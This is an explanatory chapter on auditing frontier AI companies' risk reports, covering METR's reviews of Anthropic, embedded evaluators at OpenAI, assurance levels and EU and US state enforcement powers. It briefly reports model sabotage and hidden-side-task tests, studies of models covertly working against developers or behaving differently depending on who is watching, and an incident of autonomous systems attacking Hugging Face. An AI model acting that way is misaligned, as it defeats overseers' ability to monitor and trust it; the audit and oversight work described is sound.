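An audit starts with a written agreement. It should state which models and which parts of the report the auditor will check, what material and staff the auditor will have access to, and whether the company can redact, delay or block the findings. METR agreed to review the part of the Risk Report about AI automating research, but not the chapters on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, could also veto publication. But METR was free to say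 publicly that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders might have noticed if the review had never appeared.

The auditor then splits the report into claims that could turn out to be false. METR picked out five. The main one was that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic supported this with the narrower claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, which it used as an early proxy for other fields.

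An auditor can't check every sentence of a 200-page report, so they have to choose the claims that the conclusion depends on. A good test is whether the conclusion would still stand if the claim were false. By February, Anthropic's models had maxed out most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on the survey, which asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. The sentence about the survey was therefore an obvious one to check.

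The next step is to trace the claim to the original records. For a benchmark score, such as the invented company's 62%, these would include the run logs, the model's answers, the configuration showing which version and safeguards were active, and a record of how the company interpreted the score. For a survey, they are the questionnaire, the individual replies and any later messages.

METR received the questions and summaries of the follow-up messages. Eleven participants had initially chosen "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", the lowest option on the form. The other five had answered differently, so Anthropic contacted them. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50%, and the fifth never gave a direct answer. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". The Opus 4.6 system card had mentioned the five answers and the follow-up, but only the private correspondence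 showed that one person never answered directly.

More seriously, the questionnaire couldn't show that there was only a very low chance that the model could replace a researcher, however accurately Anthropic reported the results. If all 16 participants had put that chance at 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely". The form also described the survey to staff as a main input for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers.

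The auditor also reruns some of the company's tests, or rechecks a sample of the results. Suppose a test produced thousands of graded transcripts. If the auditor checks 59 at random and finds no grading errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the grades are wrong. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of drawing 59 correct grades in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The calculation only works if the auditor picks the sample and the company has handed over every transcript.

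An auditor could rerun a survey by giving the same staff a neutrally worded version with an option for "below 1%", as METR recommended for future surveys. METR based its own conclusion partly on its earlier tests of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete.

Interviews can explain what the records leave out. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. Here, the auditor would speak privately to the five participants and ask why they changed or didn't change their answers. METR worried that people might feel more pressure in a direct conversation than in a survey. It found no reason in the summaries to suspect strong pressure,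 but it hadn't seen the messages themselves.

Before publication, the company gets a chance to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want this step to be structured so that the company can't influence the conclusions. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. It expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey, and wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the corrections. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could remove a finding by fixing the sentence after the auditor complained.

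Finally, the auditor publishes a conclusion, with its reasons and limits. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It was persuaded largely by evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field during months of public use. Quoting only METR's agreement would badly misrepresent the review. The finding covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and relied on Anthropic's summaries of what its staff had said.

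### AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's findings. Auditors need more access for higher levels and broader audits. This access can include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

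| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor still takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company supplies | The best current practice; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Some company statements, but fewer than at AAL-1 | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
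| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception that would matter | Nothing that could hide such deception | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues call the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and ask governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research and trials to change this. The survey shows why this is hard. An auditor who reads a summary of a message has to trust the person who wrote it, and even one who reads the messages themselves has to trust that none are missing. To rule out deception, the auditor would need proof that the records are complete and unaltered, that the model under test is the one the company uses, and that the company has disclosed all relevant models and training runs. They would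 have to get this proof without exposing the company's secrets, and keep it current as the systems change.

METR's review of the February report was probably closest to AAL-1, because it depended heavily on what Anthropic chose to supply. Employee-like access could support an AAL-2 audit, but only if the auditor uses it to check the company's statements instead of reading only what the company sends.

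### Why outsiders want access, and the objections

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information won't be enough to show how far people should trust the most advanced AI. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential, and outsiders often need expert help to interpret the rest. Public information also rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Other industries deal with this by letting independent auditors see confidential records and publish their conclusions. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would benefit from more demand for it, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

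*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used one of Anthropic's indicators to calculate a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

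Access also lets assessors see problems that occur before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and assessors can't check those procedures by questioning the model.

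Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. She is right about the broadest claims. An auditor can confirm how 16 people answered a survey, but can't turn their opinions into a measurement of catastrophic risk. Companies could partly address this by making narrower claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify.

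Secrecy is a harder objection to answer. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment on a question where, METR says, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where they are relying on its word.

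Audits are also expensive and slow. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. METR's review of one section of the February report took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. Narrower tasks can be faster. SecureBio produced its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but it didn't have to trace OpenAI's claims to internal records.

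Critics also worry that audits will make people feel safer than they should. Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, who calls putting auditors in the same offices as staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors may hesitate to criticise people who have become their friends. An embedded auditor who reruns a test could also get a different result than an ordinary user would. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found in August that models changed their behaviour depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with people presented as AI company employees.

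An audit can still be useful when the auditor can't see part of the evidence, but the auditor should disclose the gap and state a lower level of confidence. A buyer or regulator who reads that an auditor "reviewed" a model should ask what the auditor checked.

### Published reviews and who controlled them

METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In the first review, METR judged the redactions justified on balance. Both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions during the process.

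The second, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), is a useful model for judging redactions. The reviewers read an unredacted report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, including five passages missing from the public version. They considered the following:

- what kind of information the company had removed;
- whether its stated reasons were sound;
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's;
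- whether the missing text mattered to any of their disagreements with the report.

They found the redactions acceptable, though they thought Anthropic could have published some of one passage at little cost.

Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from the reviewers. It disclosed that an automated scan for bad incentives in its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. This was a potential gap, but Anthropic had done a basic human check of those environments, which reassured METR. Anthropic also revealed methodological problems in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out hidden side tasks without attracting attention, and the model was probably worse at this than its published score suggested. This slightly eased the reviewers' concern about the model's skill, but they became slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems.

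METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this kind of work to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

SecureBio assesses models before release and usually works less with a company's internal records. In its published principles, it commits to requesting model versions without safeguards and to disclosing which configurations it received. It also keeps some test questions within the organisation so that it can check whether a model's score depends on leaked questions. Developers see its reports in advance and can mark confidential business information for redaction, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. Where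 appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's, which makes it harder for the company to quote a finding out of context.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six team members had company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company can't veto their publications. It can still require some redactions.

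Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was published five days after the announcement but carried out under an earlier, more restrictive agreement. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

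OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

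The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access they request. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

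The table compares what the assessors could see with what the companies could keep out of the published reports.

| Assessment | What the assessors can see | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February report | Survey questions, summaries and private answers | Anthropic could redact or veto, but did neither |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on the August report | Only the internal version of the report | Anthropic could redact or veto, but did neither |
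| METR on the pace of Anthropic's research | A private version of the August report and extensive other data | Any non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
| SecureBio before a model's release | Near-final models and, if the developer agrees, versions without safeguards | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable results |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz | Selected models, training data, test results and staff | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |
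| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

OpenAI can also affect when assessors publish, because its terms provide for disclosure periods first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable if publishing a flaw at once would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that a company miscounted survey results, so an agreement should set a maximum delay for each kind of finding.

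Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Unlike a STREAM attestation, this one comes from the company itself. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

That right to describe the limits matters in all of these agreements. Anthropic has promised not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but the public can't see the redacted text, so only the assessor can tell whether the company has kept its promise. Transluce has gone further than most by committing to report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will also receive Transluce's findings without redactions, so people with authority over the company will see the results withheld from the public.

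### When a finding expires

A finding about a model can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models, the surrounding software and the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A fixed expiry date, though simpler, could leave a finding in force after a major update or cancel one when nothing had changed.

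For the claim about Opus 4.6, an auditor could state that the finding lapses if any of the following happens:

- Anthropic starts using a more capable model.
- Someone improves the model's tools or scaffolding by more than the "modest" amount in the survey question.
- The three months that the question asked about run out.
- Credible evidence emerges that the model can do an entry-level researcher's job.

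The third condition would have taken effect quickly. Anthropic was already citing the survey in February, so the forecast had expired, or nearly had, by the time METR published its review in May.

Companies often argue that an old finding still applies because the new model is similar. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was close enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities to make dangerous hidden goals very unlikely. METR saw non-public information about the changes in training and disagreed. It thought the changes were too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to provide strong reassurance, and wanted experiments showing that changes of this size don't affect a model's behaviour much.

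Anthropic's sabotage report handled this better in another section, which listed the "load-bearing" claims that would have to remain true for its assessment to cover later models. METR wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. If a developer with weaker safeguards started doing so, the model would have more opportunity to cause harm there, so the assessment could become outdated even if the model had not changed.

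An update needn't invalidate the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly. They also recommend extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. If a company replaces its model, the auditor has to test the new model's abilities, but may be able to keep a recent finding about how the company investigates reports of bad behaviour.

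An expired finding should count as unknown until someone does new checks, since the claim may still be true. Dates in the published text help readers recognise when a finding has expired. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, though it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the review's finding of low risk doesn't cover either model.

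## What regulators can demand and do with the result

A low STREAM score doesn't in itself break the law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois, the four places whose rules on model reports matter most. An authority can act only if the company left out something it had to disclose, broke its own safety framework, or published something false or misleading.

The EU demands far more information than the three American states do, but most of it goes to the regulator. The states use what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the "same core regulatory template", which requires a public report but lets the company decide most of the detail.

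### The four laws compared

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) details those duties. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the Code is voluntary and that companies can show in other ways that they comply. A company that signs must send a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. This report is a legal filing and can contain much more than the system card the company publishes.

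The American rules come from three acts. California's is SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. New York's is the RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote. Illinois's is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | What the report must contain | Who receives it | What the authority can request or test | Maximum penalty |
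|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** AI Act and Code; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Detailed reasons for the release and what would undermine them; all relevant test results and methods; at least five random samples per test; safeguards and their limits; available reports by outside evaluators | The AI Office gets the full version; the public gets a summary where necessary | Documents, information and access to the model for testing; it can also demand corrective measures, up to a recall | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
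| **California** SB 53; in force since 1 January 2026 | Basic facts such as the release date and intended uses; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under their safety framework | The public; the Office of Emergency Services gets separate summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The act gives no power to demand test files or test a model | $1 million per violation |
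| **New York** RAISE Act; in force from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services gets the internal-use summaries | No power to test a model, but the office can add reporting requirements by rule | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| **Illinois** SB 315; in force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Same as California, with the large developers' summaries in a machine-readable format | The public; the state's emergency management agency gets the internal-use summaries | A redacted copy of the independent auditor's report; no power to test a model | Same as New York |

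### What the EU regulator can see

The EU Model Report covers much of the information listed in STREAM. For each relevant test, the company must describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and compare the scores with human baselines where it has them. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. STREAM requires only one sample question, which the company can pick. Random samples are harder to cherry-pick, and the AI Office can use them to check the grading as well as the test's difficulty.

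The Code also covers details that Reed and colleagues found in none of the 2025 reports, such as a full account of elicitation. A company could therefore publish a system card that scores badly on STREAM while giving the AI Office nearly everything STREAM asks for. Signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive information from it. An outside scorer who finds a gap in a system card can't tell whether the company's filing has the same gap.

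The AI Office should have the full report, with only the redactions that national security law requires, by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it immediately sends an interim report that gives its reasons for releasing the model.

A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for releasing the model no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes, so an assessor at the AI Office can cite the exact text they graded. The company must keep more detailed descriptions of its tests and safeguards for ten years and provide them on request.

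The Code also bars a company that signs it from taking legal action against independent evaluators over their findings, if the evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure and meet certain other conditions. Under that procedure, the company can't delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out the powers that the Commission can now use:

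- **Article 91** lets it demand documents and information.
- **Article 92** lets it test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the documents don't settle whether the company has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk.
- **Article 93** lets it tell the company to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A company that ignores any of these demands risks a fine. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) summarises the procedural rules, which have been in force since 10 August and cover how companies must provide access to a model, how the Commission chooses its experts, and how a company can respond before the Commission fines it. According to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*, the draft rules let the Commission seek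 access to source code, model weights and infrastructure as well as the interface customers use.

### What the states require

State law requires much less. A developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish seven basic facts, including how to contact the company and which languages the model supports. Only a "large" developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must add the four summaries about catastrophic risk. The acts define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

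A company can put all this in its system card. None of the acts sets a minimum length or level of detail for the summaries. California and Illinois encourage companies to match industry best practice but don't require it. A company could probably comply with the law by writing a few paragraphs about a test, even if those paragraphs failed most of STREAM's criteria.

Assessors can also use two other provisions. The first bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless they made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The second requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an assessor who uses a model report to show that a developer broke one of these commitments has found a possible violation, which a STREAM score alone can't show.

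The second provision favours companies with vague frameworks, since an attorney general can't easily prove that a company broke an untestable commitment. New York tries to limit this by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. California and Illinois require only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

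Companies can redact trade secrets and information that would threaten security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But this rule doesn't require them to explain gaps that aren't redactions, such as when a company never wrote down the number of attempts per question.

In California, a company can choose another reasonable schedule for its internal-use summaries instead of submitting them every three months, while in New York the office must agree to the alternative schedule. Outsiders can't score these summaries because all three states exempt them from public-records requests.

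### What the Illinois auditor must examine and publish

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law goes beyond those of California and New York mainly by requiring an annual independent audit.

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, it must hire an auditor to check its compliance with the whole of Section 10 of the act. The auditor must therefore examine whether the company:

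- published a safety framework that covers all ten required topics, and followed it;
- reviewed the framework every year and explained any material change;
- published a complete transparency report with each new or substantially modified model;
- sent the state its summaries of internal-use risk;
- avoided materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its own compliance;
- limited its redactions to the permitted reasons and described them.

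This is an audit of compliance, and the act doesn't require the auditor to rerun any tests or decide whether a model is safe. But Section 10 bans false statements. To check compliance with that ban, the auditor has to compare at least some of the company's claims about risk with the underlying evidence, not just confirm that the right documents are on the website.

The company must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying or note-taking. These restrictions could make it hard for the auditor to keep evidence for a disputed finding.

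The auditor's report must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, name everyone who worked on the audit, and disclose any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The act sets no assurance level, so readers must judge from the description of the methods how much the auditor took on trust.

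After a state-required audit, the company has 30 days from receiving the auditor's report to post a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can ask for access to the report, but that access is also subject to redactions, so the state has no clear right to read what the company removed.

### How a reporting standard could enter the law

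A regulator can start by issuing guidance. The AI Office, for example, could announce that it will use STREAM when reading the chemical and biological sections of EU Model Reports. This would create no new duty, but companies would know which details to include, and staff would ask every company the same questions. California and Illinois already encourage companies to follow best practice, so similar guidance would fit there.

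A regulator can also use a standard as **evidence of good practice** in a dispute. If a company told the AI Office only that it had "used standard prompting", the Office could cite STREAM to show that specialists also expect companies to report the sampling method and the tools. But the Code defines "best practice" as what is "accepted amongst providers" of such models, so a standard that companies ignore doesn't qualify. The Office could still argue that the description was inadequate, because the Code separately requires companies to describe how they elicited the model.

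**Incorporation by reference** would make the standard binding. New York has the clearest route, because its new office can adopt rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that help safety and transparency. A rule could require every large developer to publish the items in the August 2025 version of STREAM for each chemical or biological benchmark. The rule should name the version so that later revisions to STREAM don't change the law. It should also require particular facts instead of a minimum score. A regulator can easily check whether a report states the number of attempts, but a company facing a $3 million penalty could reasonably dispute half a point if trained readers disagree about it.

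A separate New York bill would go further by having the office set minimum standards for the safety frameworks themselves, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The bill had been in committee since May.

A company can also bind itself to a reporting standard through its own framework. All three states require a large developer to explain how its framework incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a company promises in its framework to report every biological benchmark in line with STREAM, a report that falls short could count as a breach of the framework. The standard would then be enforceable against that company without any new rule, although the risk of a penalty gives companies a reason not to make the promise.

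A federal standard could substitute for state requirements. Illinois can designate a federal law or guidance document that has equivalent requirements for incident reporting and independent audits, and a company that complies with it then counts as complying with the Illinois act. California and New York have similar provisions, but only for incident reporting, so a federal standard designated under them couldn't replace the transparency report.

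### Missing, vague and false

When an item is missing, the authority first has to check whether the law required it. If a large developer's report omits how far outside evaluators were involved, it lacks one of the four summaries that all three state laws require, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. If the report omits the number of attempts per question, it probably doesn't violate state law, but the AI Office can look for that number in the unredacted filing and ask for it if it isn't there.

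**Vague** items are harder to act on, especially for the states. An attorney general could argue that "we assessed catastrophic risks and found them acceptable" is too empty to count as a summary, but the acts don't specify how much detail is enough. The AI Office is better placed because the Code requires a "detailed justification" for the release and "measurable" risk tiers. A company that sets its threshold at "meaningful uplift" without explaining how to measure it would struggle to meet the second requirement.

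The Code still leaves companies a lot of discretion. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies decide what counts as an adequate justification and can present value judgments as technical details. For example, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. This risks overstating the model's ability, whereas counting refusals as wrong answers risks understating it. Martino Lena accepts that the choice is defensible and that OpenAI partly disclosed it, but objects that the system card doesn't identify it as a judgment about which error to prefer.

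She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where such choices arise, and that companies record their decision at each one. The Code already requires companies to explain how they scored each test, so the Office could ask about refusals now. A common list would mainly help the Office compare companies and see which ones consistently make unusual choices.

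A **false** statement is the most serious problem, but under state law the error must be material, and a company that made it reasonably and in good faith isn't liable. To penalise an error like the one in Anthropic's sentence about its staff survey, an attorney general would have to show that one missing answer was material and that the company's reading of it was unreasonable or in bad faith.

A literally true statement can also mislead, for example when a company reports a score because it was the lowest of several. In the EU, the Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request under Article 91. That rule covers answers to the Commission, not every sentence in a published system card. A precise formal request is therefore useful even when the Office expects an unhelpful reply, because an evasive answer can itself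 be a violation.

### From a low score to a penalty

Suppose the invented company whose summary of a virology test earned 11 out of 20 points under STREAM has signed the Code, has an annual turnover of €2 billion and sells its model in the EU and all three states. Suppose also that all four laws are in force.

The assessor first checks whether the law requires the company to report any of the five items on which it scored zero. The Code covers the sampling method, as part of elicitation, and the conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. It also requires a description of how future versions of the model may differ, which is close to STREAM's criterion on predictions. It doesn't clearly require the company to report the virologists' test conditions or explain how much a given score would prove. State law requires none of the five.

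The summary has one gap that could matter to a state. It mentions that the national AI institute saw a sample question, but not whether any outside evaluator tested the model. An attorney general could ask about this, and the company could fill the gap by adding a sentence.

The AI Office then opens the company's EU Model Report. If the sampling method is there, the matter ends, although the public report is still incomplete. Suppose it isn't there, and the company replies to an informal question that it "followed standard practice". The Office can now send a formal request under Article 91, with its legal basis, purpose and a deadline. The questions should be narrow enough that the company can't answer them with generalities:

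> For the 120-question virology test, state how many times you ran it on the helpful-only version, the score from each run, and how you chose the figure of 62%. Attach the logs. Explain why a score above the virologists' average of 48% is consistent with your conclusion that the model could not give meaningful help.

Suppose the logs show ten runs of a test, with an average score of 71% and a best of 79%, but the company published only the lowest score. The Code requires all relevant results, so nine are missing from the filing. If the Office doubts the logs, it can have independent experts rerun the test under Article 92. If the experts confirm the higher scores and find a serious risk, the Office can demand stronger safeguards or restrict the model under Article 93.

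The Commission can also start proceedings for a fine. It sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company can see the file and respond in writing. Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission would have to show that the company had breached the AI Act itself, for instance the duties to document and assess the model. The maximum fine would be €60 million, which is 3% of the company's turnover. For a company with a turnover of €300 million, 3% would be only €9 million, so the maximum would be €15 million instead.

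An attorney general would have a harder case. The 62% figure was accurate but misleading, because readers would assume it was typical. The company could reply that even 62% was well above the virologists' 48%, so the higher scores wouldn't have changed anyone's view. The state might do better to challenge the conclusion that the model "could not give meaningful help", particularly if internal messages showed that staff didn't believe it. But none of the state acts gives the attorney general a way to demand those messages or the logs. The state would have to use its general investigative powers or get them through the courts after suing.

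If the attorney general won, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million in each state. The acts don't specify whether five misleading sentences in one report count as one violation or five, so the limit could be higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, which only just qualifies as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A penalty of that size is unlikely to change a release decision, though a public finding that the company misled people about a weapons risk might.

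### Enforcement so far

Companies have had duties under the EU rules since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission announced the next day that enforcement had begun (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month later, so the model's report is one of the first from a leading company that the AI Office could follow up with a formal demand. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

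California has been able to seek penalties for most of 2026, but New York and Illinois can't enforce their acts until 1 January 2027 at the earliest. California's Office of Emergency Services has a secure portal where developers and the public can report critical safety incidents and developers file their internal-use summaries, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page offers no option for reporting an incomplete or misleading model report, so an assessor who finds one would have to take it to the attorney general. In the EU, companies that build products on someone else's model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a systemic risk.

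The states' annual reports won't show much about how regulators handle weak model reports. California's first is due by January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. They will contain anonymised, combined information about safety incidents, but none of the acts requires the state to publish how many model reports it read, questioned or found inadequate. Regulators could publish those figures voluntarily. Without them, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a regulator is resolving problems privately or not looking for them.

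### Disclosure, verification or statutory access

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower" and "very light-touch". There is a good case for this approach. Companies know the most about their own models, and if a law prescribed a particular benchmark, every new model could soon pass it. Disclosure costs companies little money, spares smaller developers, and gives outside specialists material to criticise. The law's ban on false statements also makes it riskier for a company to publish a reassuring claim that its own staff doubt.

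But the act requires only summaries in whatever form the company chooses, even though its own findings say that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Someone also has to discover a false statement before the state can penalise it. An outsider with only the published text would not have known about the invented company's other nine runs.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. It proposes trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report regards SB 53 as a first step and says California will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. That seems right, and perhaps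 understated, because the act lets the state punish false claims but gives it no new way to find them.

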